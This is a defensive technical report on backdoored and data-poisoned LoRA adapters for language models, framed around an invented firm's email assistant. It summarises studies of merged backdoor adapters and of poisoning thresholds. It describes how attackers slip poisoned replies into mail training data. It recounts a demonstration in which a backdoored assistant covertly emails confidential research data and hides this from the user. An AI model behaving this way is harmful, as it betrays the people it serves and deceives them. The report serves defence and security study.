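To reach many victims, an attacker needs many tempting adapters, and poisoning each one separately takes work. Liu and colleagues trained the backdoor once, as an adapter with no useful skill, and then merged it with adapters for ordinary tasks. Merging needs no further training, so an attacker could publish compromised copies of many popular adapters with very little effort. The attacker needs the base model, the useful adapters and examples of the bad behaviour, but not the useful adapters' training data.

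The backdoors in this study made the model comply with harmful requests, give hostile answers or refuse to answer at all. The table shows averages for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, using the form of merging that Liu and colleagues recommend to an attacker who wants to avoid notice:

| Task | Score with the honest adapter | Score after merging | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
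| Commonsense questions | 87.5 | 84.7 | 95.8% |
| Medical questions | 65.0 | 62.5 | 98.1% |
| Programming problems | 43.7 | 34.0 | 99.6% |

The base model scored 70.4 on the commonsense questions without any adapter. A user who downloaded the compromised version would see a large improvement, and would have no reason to complain unless they had also tried the uncompromised one. The programming adapter lost more than a fifth of its score, which a careful user might notice. Results on other base models were similar but varied more. On a Mistral model, the attack success rate was 99% for the medical and programming adapters and 73% for the commonsense ones.

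An honest publisher who merges several downloaded adapters into a better one could also pass on a backdoor without knowing it. The backdoor may not survive merging intact. With the simplest form of merging, the attack success rate on the commonsense adapters fell to 55%. But even a weakened backdoor is unwelcome in a mail tool, so a firm that accepts a merged adapter needs to know where each of the original adapters came from.

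### Working from the published weights alone

Chen and colleagues gave their attacker only what publishers typically put on a hub: the adapter's weights, configuration and documentation. In their method, CBA, a language model generates inputs that suit the adapter's task, and the adapter's answers replace the missing training data. The attacker trains a poisoned adapter on these examples and blends it with the original. The blend stays closest to the original in the parts that matter most for the adapter's intended task.

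They attacked six adapters that other people had published. False trigger rate in the table means the share of inputs without the full trigger that set off the bad behaviour anyway:

| What the adapter was for | What the backdoor made it do | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether chatbot replies are safe | Approve harmful replies | 82% | 7% |
| General conversation | Disparage a politician | 78% | 35% |
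| Masking personal details | Leave the details visible | 77% | 18% |
| Medical advice | Recommend one brand of medicine | 67% | 34% |
| Writing satirical news in Russian | Insert a set sentence | 94% | 14% |
| Turning questions into database queries | Write a query that deletes data | 94% | 26% |

The adapters still performed their legitimate tasks well. On the tasks that Chen and colleagues scored out of 100, scores fell by at most 1.4 points, and two adapters scored higher.

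The false triggers are a serious weakness for the attacker. Some test inputs contained part of the trigger, which makes the test harder than ordinary use. But the conversation and medical adapters had topics as triggers, and when Chen and colleagues replaced the topic with unrelated content, about a third of the replies still showed the bad behaviour. A mail tool that went wrong on a third of ordinary messages would not stay in use for long. An attacker can adjust the blend to favour success over secrecy, and the attack on the conversation adapter then succeeded 94% of the time, with false triggers on 75% of inputs.

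Two of the six adapters resemble components that a mail tool might use. A firm could use one adapter to mask personal details in messages before storing them or passing them to an outside service. If that adapter had a backdoor, anyone who knew the trigger could put it in a message and have a good chance of getting the details through unmasked. A backdoor in an adapter that flags suspicious mail could let the attacker's messages through.

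The studies disagree about how well the older FUSION method works. Liu and colleagues measured average attack success rates of 90% to 99.6% on Llama 3.1, while Chen and colleagues measured 21% to 64% on the first four adapters in the table above. Both teams ran their own adaptation of FUSION to compare it with the method they were proposing, which may have affected how carefully they adapted it. They also used different base models and tasks. A high success rate in one of these studies shows what a competent attacker can sometimes achieve, but it is a poor predictor of how well an attack will work with any particular adapter.

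### An assistant that emailed confidential data

The demonstrations closest to a real email assistant come from companies. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment at the security firm Origin, which published it in June 2026. Kaplan took a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, small enough to run in a web browser, and trained an adapter on about 200 examples written by another model. The resulting assistant served an imaginary researcher at a pharmaceutical company and had tools to send email, search and save notes.

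The assistant was supposed to handle general questions about pharmacology normally. When a request contained confidential research data, it did the following:

1. The model wrote a short passage of reasoning, which labelled the data as something to pass on. Many chat programs hide such passages from the user.
2. It made a tool call to email the name of the compound, the measurements and the name of the project to an outside address. Nobody had typed this address, because the model had learned it in training.
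3. It wrote a reply on the researcher's topic that did not mention the email.

In Kaplan's scenario, the researcher sees only the reply. The attacker doesn't have to send the assistant a message, unlike at Alder & Finch, where the trigger arrived in an outsider's message. The researcher's own work triggers the adapter, and could do so again on every confidential project. The attacker doesn't need to know who has installed the adapter either, since the stolen data identifies the project it came from.

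Security specialists often warn about assistants that combine private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. A backdoored model needs only the private data and a way to send it out. Kaplan slightly overstates this when he argues that it needs only a way to send information out, but he is right that blocking all text from strangers would not have protected his researcher.

The demonstration provides little evidence of how well such an attack works. The email tool was a dummy that sent nothing, Kaplan gives no success rate, and he warns that the model is deliberately weak. The reply in his example is also less convincing than he suggests. The researcher had asked for help writing a section of a document and got a three-line summary instead. An attentive user might not suspect theft, but would probably notice that the assistant had not done the job. A larger model would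 presumably write a more convincing reply to hide the theft.

Red Hat repeated the experiment in September 2026 with Origin's published code and the same base model. Training took about six and a half minutes on a consumer graphics card, used 270 examples and produced a 35 MB adapter. The examples included routine emails, so the assistant still sent legitimate messages when the user asked for them.

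Red Hat then ran four prompts with the adapter off and on. The model leaked nothing with the adapter off, but with it on, the model tried to email the data in response to both prompts that contained confidential material. It behaved properly on the other two, one of which was a request to email a colleague. Here too the email tool was a stand-in, which wrote to a file on the same computer.

Four prompts are too few to estimate a success rate. A backdoor that worked only half the time would still succeed on both confidential prompts 25% of the time. One that misfired on a third of ordinary requests, like Chen and colleagues' conversation adapter, would avoid misfiring on either harmless prompt 44% of the time. Red Hat reused Origin's code, so its result confirms that the code works on another machine but does not independently test the idea.

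Both firms sell protection against this kind of attack. Origin's software monitors what AI agents do on a user's computer, and Kaplan's article ends by presenting it. Red Hat recommends controls in its own platform. Both also dismiss inspecting weights as a defence, which favours the other defences they sell. These commercial interests don't make the demonstration false, and anyone can check the published code, but they are a good reason to be wary of either firm's claims about how urgent the threat is.

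### What an attacker would need to know about a mail tool

Suppose a developer at Alder & Finch downloads an adapter advertised as writing polite, well-organised replies to suppliers. If the adapter is malicious, the harm it can do depends partly on how much its maker knew about tools like the firm's.

An attacker needs the least knowledge to change the wording of a draft, because they only have to guess that people will use the adapter for business correspondence. A backdoor could then add a link to drafts, or text accepting new bank details, in any tool with a suitable base model.

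Making the tool send a message is harder, because a tool call works only if it has the name and format that the surrounding software requires. Dong and colleagues' attacker could read LangChain's code, and Kaplan built the adapter and the test software together. An outsider would not normally know the format inside a commercial mail product. This protection is weak, because many products probably use an obvious name for the function that sends email, and the model's prompt usually includes a description of its tools. But none of these experiments tested an adapter in a tool that the adapter's maker had never seen.

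A backdoor can also survive a change of base model. Dong and colleagues combined their FUSION adapters with four different fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, at three sizes, and the attacker's text appeared in 80% to 100% of triggered replies. A firm that moved a suspect adapter to a newer fine-tuned version of the same base model could easily transfer the backdoor too.

The gains from adapters described in the previous section are modest, so Alder & Finch has little reason to let a stranger's adapter read its mail. If the developer wants to try one, invented messages and a tool that cannot send anything would be enough.

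### Evidence of real attacks

All the attacks described above were experiments. Dong and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and, on its recommendation, searched huntr, a site that pays people who report security flaws in AI software. They found no reports of malicious adapters. That check covered only one site, around 2024, so malicious adapters may have been in use even then. Kaplan looked for public evidence that any government gives its country's AI laboratories a ready-made backdoor adapter, and found none. Liu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and Red Hat base their warnings on experiments, not on recorded attacks with malicious language-model adapters.

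The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that malicious adapters are rare. A well-made backdoor produces few complaints, and a firm whose data leaked through one might blame a stolen password. But criminals may not need the technique, since an ordinary phishing email costs less and doesn't require the victim to have installed a particular file. Nobody knows how common malicious adapters are, and the experiments can't show this because they measure what happens after somebody has loaded one.

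A news story about a "malicious model" on a hub may concern a different problem. Some file formats for weights can contain program code, which runs on the user's computer when software opens the file and can steal passwords or install other programs. A scanner can search for this code, and a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, keeps it out. A backdoored adapter works just as well in safetensors, and a clean scan does not rule one out, because the harm comes from what the model writes and which tool calls it makes. Malicious code in a hub file is therefore evidence that attackers upload files to hubs, but not that they have used backdoored adapters.

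## Checking where an adapter came from and whether it has been altered

Before a firm runs somebody else's adapter, it can check who published the file, whether anyone has changed it, whether opening it could run code, and which base model it fits. These checks can stop an attacker who imitates a supplier's account or swaps a file on a server, but they can't reveal a backdoor that was in the adapter when its maker released it.

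### Identifying the publisher

Suppose the developer at Alder & Finch wants to use an adapter for supplier correspondence made by Pellworth, another invented company. She should reach Pellworth's page on the hub through a link on its own website, since anybody can open an account with a similar name. OWASP gives the example of an attacker who publishes a fake copy of the language model WizardLM after the real one was taken down.

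An attacker can also upload a malicious file to a publisher's real account. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) reports that any member of a Hugging Face organisation with write permission could modify all of its models, so one stolen password might be enough to alter any of them. Publishers can sign each upload with a personal key, but the same study found signed uploads in only 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%). According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face did not expose its users' public keys, so outsiders had to trust the site's display of whether a signature was valid. Practice may have improved since these studies.

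Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) explains that a company's automated build system can now prove its identity when it uploads a model, instead of storing a secret token. This means there is no stored token to steal, but an attacker who can change the build system's instructions can still publish under the company's name.

### Pinning an exact version by its digest

A digest is a fixed-length number that a program computes from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters, for a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest, so the developer can safely treat two files as identical if their digests match.

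How much a match proves depends on where the developer got the reference digest. An attacker who controls Pellworth's page can replace both the adapter and the digest printed beside it. If the developer recorded the digest when the firm approved the adapter, a match proves that the file is the one the firm approved, but not who made it.

Pinning means configuring the tool to accept only the file with the recorded digest. Red Hat warns against requesting an adapter by a label such as "latest", because the publisher can later attach that label to a different file. If a server downloads the adapter from a public hub every time it starts, a change on the hub goes live without anyone at the firm deploying it. The developer should pin the base model too, since an adapter's configuration often names the base model but not its version.

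The check must cover the configuration as well as the weights. If an attacker changes α in Pellworth's configuration from 32 to 320 but leaves the weights alone, the adapter acts ten times as strongly on every matrix it adapts, yet the digest of the weights file still matches. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes the same gap in signing, where publishers who sign only the weights leave the prompt templates and other supporting files open to tampering. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack in that study, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

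### Verifying a signature

A digital signature connects a digest to a publisher's identity. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, or OMS, applies this to models. OpenSSF is an industry foundation for the security of open-source software. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that can cover weights, configuration and other files together. For an adapter, it would work as follows:

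1. Pellworth's signing program computes a digest for each file in the adapter's folder and lists the digests in a manifest.
2. The program signs the manifest with the private key and saves the result as a separate file, so the adapter itself doesn't change.
3. Alder & Finch's software checks the signature with the public key.
4. The software recomputes the digest of each file and compares it with the manifest. If any file differs, it rejects the adapter.

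The firm still has to know that the public key belongs to Pellworth. OMS accepts company certificates and ordinary keys. It also works with Sigstore, a service that lets publishers sign files without having to look after a long-lived key. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), the publisher logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the files. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log.

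When the developer checks a Sigstore signature, she must specify whose it should be. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the expected identity and the identity provider. A tool that accepted any valid signature would not stop an attacker from signing a malicious adapter under their own name and passing the check.

A valid signature from Pellworth's identity proves that Pellworth, or someone in control of that identity, signed exactly these files. The signature is valid wherever the firm got its copy, so a dishonest hub can't alter the adapter unnoticed. But the signature on an old version stays valid after Pellworth withdraws that version, so the firm also needs the pinned digest to stop an attacker from supplying a genuine but outdated adapter.

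The timing of the check also matters. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends verifying files right after download and ideally again just before loading them. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) considers an attacker who replaces an adapter in a writable folder after the software has verified it. Alder & Finch can make this attack harder by moving approved adapters to storage that the server can read but not change.

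### How widely publishers sign models

Large companies have started to sign their own models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Google's model hub, Kaggle, has integrated OMS.

Few users seem to check the signatures automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that verification is still manual on the servers that download and run models, although Red Hat ships a tool that can add it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software library for the format, was still labelled "alpha" in October 2025, which normally means its developers expect to change it.

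There seems to be no published count of signed adapters. Even Red Hat, which sells signing tools, calls the habit of using them for adapters "the gap to close". Most adapters on a public hub probably have no signature that the developer can check. Without one, she can only pin the digest of the version she examined, which protects her from later changes but not from anything harmful already in that version.

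### Inspecting the file format

Some older adapter files use pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects. These instructions can make Python import a function and call it with values stored in the file, so opening the file can run code that its maker chose.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows how code can be added to a file that contains one sentence of text. The example inserts an instruction to call "exec", a Python function that runs text as code. When the user opens the file, the added code runs first, and then the user gets the original sentence. An adapter could likewise run malicious code and still load and work normally.

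A safetensors file contains the names, shapes and values of matrices and has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker cannot use the format itself to run code. A fault in the software that reads the file could still cause problems. *Beyond F1* (2026) notes that PyTorch, the library that many developers use to train models, also has a restricted loading mode for pickle files.

Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (2026) found pickle models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. A firm can refuse adapters in this format, since PEFT normally saves them as safetensors files. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle as an example of a rule that a firm might enforce alongside signature checks.

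Converting a stranger's pickle file to safetensors still carries risk, because the conversion program has to read the pickle file. OWASP also warns that attackers can manipulate shared conversion services to tamper with models.

The safetensors format makes an adapter safer to open but doesn't protect the people who use it, because the file can still contain a backdoor's weights. Red Hat's malicious adapter was a safetensors file. OWASP blurs the difference between harmful code and harmful weights when it describes a compromised LoRA adapter with "malicious code" that can activate while the model runs.

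### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the hub runs every file through a malware scanner each time somebody uploads a change. For pickle files, it also lists the functions that the file would import and highlights suspicious ones. Two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, also scan models. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that JFrog's tool analyses any code it finds in a file, because such code is not always malicious. VirusTotal (2025), a service that analyses suspicious files, announced in October that it was connecting its analysis to the hub.

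A file that has passed these scans could still contain malicious code. Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan is not foolproof. JFrog, which promotes a competing scanner, found three flaws in PickleScan that let malicious files through. *DITTO* describes how a file can also escape detection by disguising the function it will call. If a file has no badge, its scan may be unfinished or have failed, so the developer shouldn't treat a missing warning as a pass.

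All these scanners look for harmful code or known malware. As Hugging Face describes them, none tests how the model replies to messages, so they can't detect a backdoor. An adapter from another source may have had even less scrutiny. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Hugging Face was the only major hub with built-in scanners.

### Matching the adapter to its base model

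An adapter can load without an error on a base model other than the one it was made for. The 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have matrices of the same shape, so software can add an adapter for one to the other. *Audit Before You Merge* found such a mismatch in 66% of the adapters in its sample that would load. It also tried four candidate adapters for version 0.3 of a Mistral model, two of which listed version 0.1 or 0.2 as their base.

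An adapter trained on Llama 3 but listed for Llama 3.1 changed the newer model's behaviour in visible but meaningless ways. When the researchers merged a set of adapters that included it, the model's score on a test of school mathematics fell by 21.7 points. When they left out the defective adapters, including this one, the score fell by 9.2 points, and the mislabelled adapter accounted for almost all of the difference.

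The audit's first check is that the base model named in the adapter's configuration exactly matches the one in use, including the version number. The second measures how much the adapter changes the model:

size of change = √(sum of the squares of all entries in (α/r)BA, over every adapted matrix)

The researchers required a score of at least 1.0. Four sound adapters scored between 1.07 and 16.62, while one supposed programming adapter scored 0.02, which means it did practically nothing. The threshold suited the researchers' models, but a firm with a different base model would have to choose its own. The researchers point out that an adapter can pass both checks and still contain a backdoor.

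A third check compares the file's contents with its configuration. *Bilateral Protection* used a rank-16 adapter for a small Qwen model with 28 layers. The adapter changed seven matrices per layer and used two thin matrices for each, so the file should contain 28 × 7 × 2 = 392 matrices. Anything extra, such as a whole replacement layer, would need an explanation.

The base model named in an adapter's configuration is only the publisher's claim. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) studies ways to identify the original base model from the adapter's weights. For now, it is easier to ask the publisher for the base model's digest.

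### Recording provenance

A provenance record should let the firm work out, perhaps a year later, what it installed and why. For Pellworth's adapter, the developer would write down:

- the publisher's identity and how she confirmed it;
- the digest of every file in the adapter, and of the base model;
- what Pellworth says about the training data and process, with any signed statements;
- who approved the adapter, when, and after which tests.

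If Pellworth won't describe the training data, the entry should be "unknown". That will be common, since few publishers in Chen and colleagues' survey released what is needed to repeat the training.

An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) records such information in a form that software can read. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Every bill had the fields that the format requires, but details of limitations and safety risks, and even a meaningful description of the model, were often incomplete or missing.

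The researchers generated these bills themselves, so the study does not show that publishers supply them. It also did not count adapters separately. A tool that works from a model's public page can only reorganise what the publisher chose to write there, and according to *TAIBOM* (2025), the claims in current formats often cannot be verified. Erfan and colleagues describe a more promising system, AIBoMGen, which produces a signed bill during training, including digests and details of the data. The firm would then have a record made by the training system itself, before anyone had a reason to alter it.

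### A correctly signed adapter with a backdoor

Suppose Pellworth trains its adapter on replies written by its customers' staff. An attacker takes over a clerk's account at one of these customers and adds replies that accept new bank details whenever a supplier mentions "the Larkfield schedule". Nobody at Pellworth notices. The company trains the adapter, signs it and publishes it, and Alder & Finch runs every check:

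| Check | Result | Why the backdoor survives |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Pellworth's real account | Pellworth is honest but doesn't know about the poisoned replies |
| Digest | Matches | The backdoor was there when Pellworth computed the digest |
| Signature | Valid, from Pellworth | Pellworth did release this file |
| File format | Safetensors, clean scan | The file contains no code |
| Base model | Correct version | The attacker wants the adapter to work |
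| Provenance | Complete and signed | The record names the dataset but not the bad examples in it |

Checks of an adapter's origin and integrity can all give accurate results even when the adapter will draft the attacker's reply. Only examining the training data or testing the adapter's behaviour has a chance of finding the problem.

The outcome could be different if a dishonest employee at Pellworth swapped the adapter between training and publication. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible for this reason. If the training system signs the adapter as soon as training finishes, and Pellworth signs again when it publishes, the two digests won't match if the adapter was swapped in between. Someone has to compare them, and a dishonest employee who controls the training system can defeat the check.

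Once somebody finds the poisoned replies, Pellworth can look up in the records which versions it trained on the dataset containing them and send their digests to its customers. Alder & Finch can then search its servers for those exact files, even if an employee has renamed them.

### Apple's rules for outside developers

Apple controlled distribution more tightly when it let outside developers attach adapters to its on-device language model. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* says that developers can train and test an adapter locally without special permission. To deploy one in an app, they must request an entitlement, which is Apple's permission for the app to use a restricted feature.

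Apple also ties adapters to versions of its model. Each release of the training toolkit contains the model files for a particular range of operating systems, and the developer must train a separate adapter with each release. *Foundation Models Custom Adapters* (Crosley, 2026) quotes Apple's guide as saying that an app gets an error if it has no compatible adapter for the device. An error is inconvenient but much safer than silently running a mismatched adapter and model, as happened with the Llama 3 adapter.

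The entitlement lets Apple decide which developers may ship adapters. On its page, Apple tells developers to evaluate quality and safety themselves, and doesn't mention doing its own tests of what an adapter has learned. Developers could also host adapters on their own servers, so an app's users depended on the developer's security as well as Apple's.

Apple is now ending this scheme. According to its page, toolkit 26.0.0 is the last release and does not work with version 27 or later of Apple's operating systems. A reply, evidently from Apple staff, in the June 2026 thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* on Apple's developer forum confirms that version 27 no longer supports adapters. *SystemLanguageModel*, Apple's current reference page for the on-device model, no longer lists a way to load an adapter.

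The entitlement and the version rule therefore matter only for apps on version 26. Apple lists one model for versions 26.0 to 26.3 and another for 26.4, but offers a single toolkit for all of version 26. The documentation does not make clear whether one adapter works with both models, so a developer with an existing adapter should test it on each.

Apple now lets apps work with language models from other providers. A mail app could presumably use one of these with its own adapter, but the developer would have to make sure the adapter matched the version of the model. The change affects outside developers' adapters and does not mean Apple has stopped using its own feature adapters.

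### What official and industry guidance asks for

OWASP's supply-chain entry advises firms to use models only from verifiable sources and to check them with signatures and file hashes (digests). It also advises them to keep a signed inventory of components and regularly review suppliers' security. For models that run on users' devices, it also recommends encryption and integrity checks.

The entry lists LoRA adapters among the risks and mentions them in two of its attack scenarios, both involving a compromised supplier. But its recommendations refer to models, data and code in general. A firm could follow them for its base model and still overlook a 35 MB adapter, so its own rules should mention adapters by name.

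*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* lists NIST's January 2018 guidance on code signing and a May 2021 US executive order among the events that might have encouraged publishers to sign software. Both predate the LoRA paper. A supplier that cites such general software rules may sign its app but not the adapters the app downloads later, so a buyer should ask which files the signature covers.

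## Training an adapter on email and messages: how poisoned data gets in and how to keep it out

A firm that trains its own adapter doesn't have to trust a stranger's weights, but its training data becomes the weak point. There seems to be no published test of poisoning an adapter through mail. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) says there has been less research on how feasible it is to attack fine-tuning data than on how feasible it is to attack text on the public web. The likely routes therefore have to be inferred from how mail tools handle messages, though experiments on other tasks give some idea of how many poisoned examples an attacker would need.

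### From inbox to training example

Suppose a supplier asks the accounts office at Alder & Finch to resend an invoice, and a clerk replies. The exchange could become a training example as follows:

1. The mail server stores the supplier's message in the inbox and the clerk's reply in the sent folder, usually with the supplier's text quoted underneath.
2. An export program matches each sent reply with the message it answers, using identifiers in the mail headers.
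3. A cleaning program removes signatures, legal notices and quoted text.
4. The training program takes the supplier's message as the input and the clerk's remaining words as the target, which is the text the model should learn to write.
5. During training, the program adjusts the adapter so that the model gives the target a higher probability when the input is in its prompt.

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is for one example:

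loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

The input is x, the tokens of the target are y₁ to yₙ, and p is the probability the model assigns to each target token, given x and the target tokens before it. The sum has no term for the words of x, so a supplier can influence when the model gives a certain kind of reply, but the clerk decides what that reply is.

This protection depends on computing the loss only on the target, so the developer should confirm that the training does this. Joining the input and target into one text and computing the loss on all of it is simpler, but the adapter then also learns to write what outsiders write.

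An attacker who controls only the inputs can still try to exploit honest replies. A supplier could send several messages that mention "the Larkfield schedule" and ask for harmless changes, such as a new contact name. The clerks would truthfully answer that they have updated their records. If the adapter learned to associate the phrase with that answer, the attacker could later include the phrase in a request to change bank details. This might well fail, because the training set would also contain ordinary requests to change bank details, paired with the proper reply. But the attacker needs no access to the firm, and no single message looks suspicious.

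An adapter that summarises mail is more exposed to poisoning. Employees rarely write summaries, so the developer will probably have a larger model write the summaries used for training, as Apple did. An attacker could then change those summaries by hiding instructions in incoming messages, without having to fool an employee.

### How an outsider's words can end up in the reply

Quoted text is the simplest route for poisoned data. If the cleaning program misjudges where the clerk's words end, part of the supplier's message becomes part of the training target. Mail programs mark quotations in different ways, and some people reply between the lines of the original. An attacker can try unusual layouts on common cleaning tools until the text gets through.

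When an employee forwards an outsider's email, the forwarded copy is in the sent folder under the employee's name, even if the employee added only "see below". An export program that treats everything in that folder as the employee's writing would use the outsider's whole message as a training target.

Outsiders can also ask for particular wording. A supplier might write "please confirm by replying with the text below", and a busy clerk may paste it without much thought. A check on who sent the message would not reject that text, because the clerk did send it. If someone alters a reply template the whole office uses, the new wording could appear in hundreds of training targets.

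Shared mailboxes make it hard to tell who wrote a reply. Permanent staff, contractors and automatic responders may all send mail from the same address, and the export program attributes all of it to one author.

An attacker who takes over a clerk's account has the most control, because they can write both halves of each training pair. They can send messages containing the trigger from an outside address and answer them from the clerk's account. A few dozen such exchanges would not take long, and no real supplier would receive anything odd.

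The last route is through the tool's own drafts. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the model add a sentence to a draft, and the clerk sends it without noticing. If the firm later trains on sent mail, that sentence becomes a training target, so an injection that affected one reply could contribute to a lasting change in the weights. A backdoored adapter could also pass its behaviour to its successor this way, even if the firm trained the new adapter from scratch, because the old one's bad replies would be in the training set.

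### How many poisoned examples it takes

Lelle's experiment with adapters that label prompts as malicious or benign has the most detailed counts for LoRA. To make a poisoned example, Lelle copied a malicious prompt from the training set, put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of it and labelled it benign. (RFCs are numbered documents about internet technology.) The 546 clean examples stayed in the set. The table shows the attack success rate for two sizes of Qwen model, with rank-16 adapters:

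| Poisoned examples added | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

Some of these figures are averages of three training runs and others come from a single run. With 18 to 22 poisoned examples, the smaller model's results varied a lot from run to run, and Lelle suggests that some prompts work better as poisoned examples than others. With 23 examples, the average passed 90%. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed above 94% for both models.

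Lelle also gives the threshold as 4.2% of the training data, but equates this with 25 examples in one place and 23 in another. Adding 25 examples to 546 makes them 4.4% of the total, so the counts are clearer than the percentage.

The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples, so a firm can't assume that a more capable base model will resist poisoning better. A lower rank weakened the attack, but doubling the rank to 32 left the success rate at 100%. The attack's success rate averaged 79% on the smaller Qwen model with 25 poisoned examples and a longer trigger made mostly of common words. On a 1-billion-weight Llama model, success rates ranged from about 27% to 97% across three runs with 25 examples and the original trigger.

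An attacker can't fully control which part of a trigger the adapter learns. With 50 poisoned examples, the smaller Qwen model responded to 96% of citations of other RFCs, but only 17% of similar citations of other standards. In two of the three Llama adapters, the word "per" had become the trigger. Those two adapters also responded to most prompts that began with the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", probably because the model's tokenizer splits "per" from the rest of "perfunctory". At Alder & Finch, an adapter poisoned with the trigger "the Larkfield schedule" might respond to any mention of a schedule. That would make the attack easier to trigger, but honest suppliers would also set it off, and staff might notice.

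Souly and colleagues tested whether a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. Their main experiments covered pretraining, the initial training of a base model on general text, and used poisoned documents to make models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were too few. The largest models needed no more than the smallest, even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

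The figure of 250 is weak evidence of how many emails would poison an adapter. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the attacks as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The backdoors also didn't persist through the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are closer to training a mail adapter. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed, and did the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

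If mail behaves the same way, Alder & Finch can't dilute poisoned replies by training on more mail. A given number of them would be about as dangerous among 100,000 clean replies as among 1,000, and a larger archive would give an attacker more chances to insert them.

### Why 25 may be the wrong number for a mailbox

Lelle's results come from a single-author preprint on one classification task. Poisoning an adapter that drafts replies could well take more than 25 examples, because a reply can go wrong in many ways that are useless to an attacker.

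The experiment also made the trigger unusually easy to learn. Every poisoned prompt also appeared in the clean data without the trigger and with the opposite label, so only the trigger could account for the difference. Poisoned emails would probably vary more in wording and have no such counterparts. Lelle's training ran for 200 steps of 16 examples each, or between five and six passes through the 571 examples. A developer who makes a single pass exposes the model to each poisoned reply only once.

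But the number could also be lower. The 7-billion-weight model needed 15 examples or fewer, and a commercial drafting tool may use a much larger model.

Dong and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples to attack a medical adapter that wrote whole replies, and their result doesn't show whether fewer would have worked. Developers should plan for an attack that needs dozens of examples and should not treat 24 as safe.

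### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* that LoRA resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning did, but was more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, in which wrong examples make the model less accurate.

The paper's explanation starts from how much training on one example changes the model's output for another. If x and x′ are a layer's inputs for two different messages, that layer's contribution depends on x·x′ in full fine-tuning. With LoRA, it depends on (Ax)·(Ax′), where A is the thin matrix that reduces each input to r numbers. A backdoor requires the model to treat a message with the trigger differently from an almost identical message without it. An adapter that represents each message with only a few numbers is less able to distinguish the two. For the same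 reason, a wrong example interferes more with the right ones.

This theory assumes extremely wide networks that behave more simply during training than real ones, so the experiments matter more. Liang and colleagues trained BERT-large, an older and much smaller language model, on six classification tasks. With random wrong labels on 5% to 35% of the examples, rank-8 LoRA generally lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as the errors increased. With a backdoor planted in 0.1% to 0.45% of the examples, LoRA's accuracy under attack was up to 30% higher than full fine-tuning's on some tasks and about the same on one. Raising the rank made LoRA more resistant to wrong labels but less resistant to backdoors.

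Liang and colleagues recommend the lowest rank that still performs the task well. Lelle's result at rank 8 supports this, but a backdoor that works half the time is still serious when the attacker can send another email. A low-rank adapter also handles careless or mistaken replies worse, and these are much more common in a mailbox than planted ones. Choosing a rank is therefore a minor precaution that can't replace cleaning the data.

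### Training one adapter across several firms

Several firms can use federated learning to train a shared adapter without showing each other their mail. Each firm trains a copy of the adapter on its own messages and sends only the weights to a server. The server combines the copies and sends the result back for another round. Nobody can inspect all the training data, because it is never collected in one place.

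Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied what happens when every participant is honest but some have poisoned data without knowing it. They describe the change in an affected participant's weights roughly as:

change ≈ (1 − λ) × task + λ × backdoor + noise

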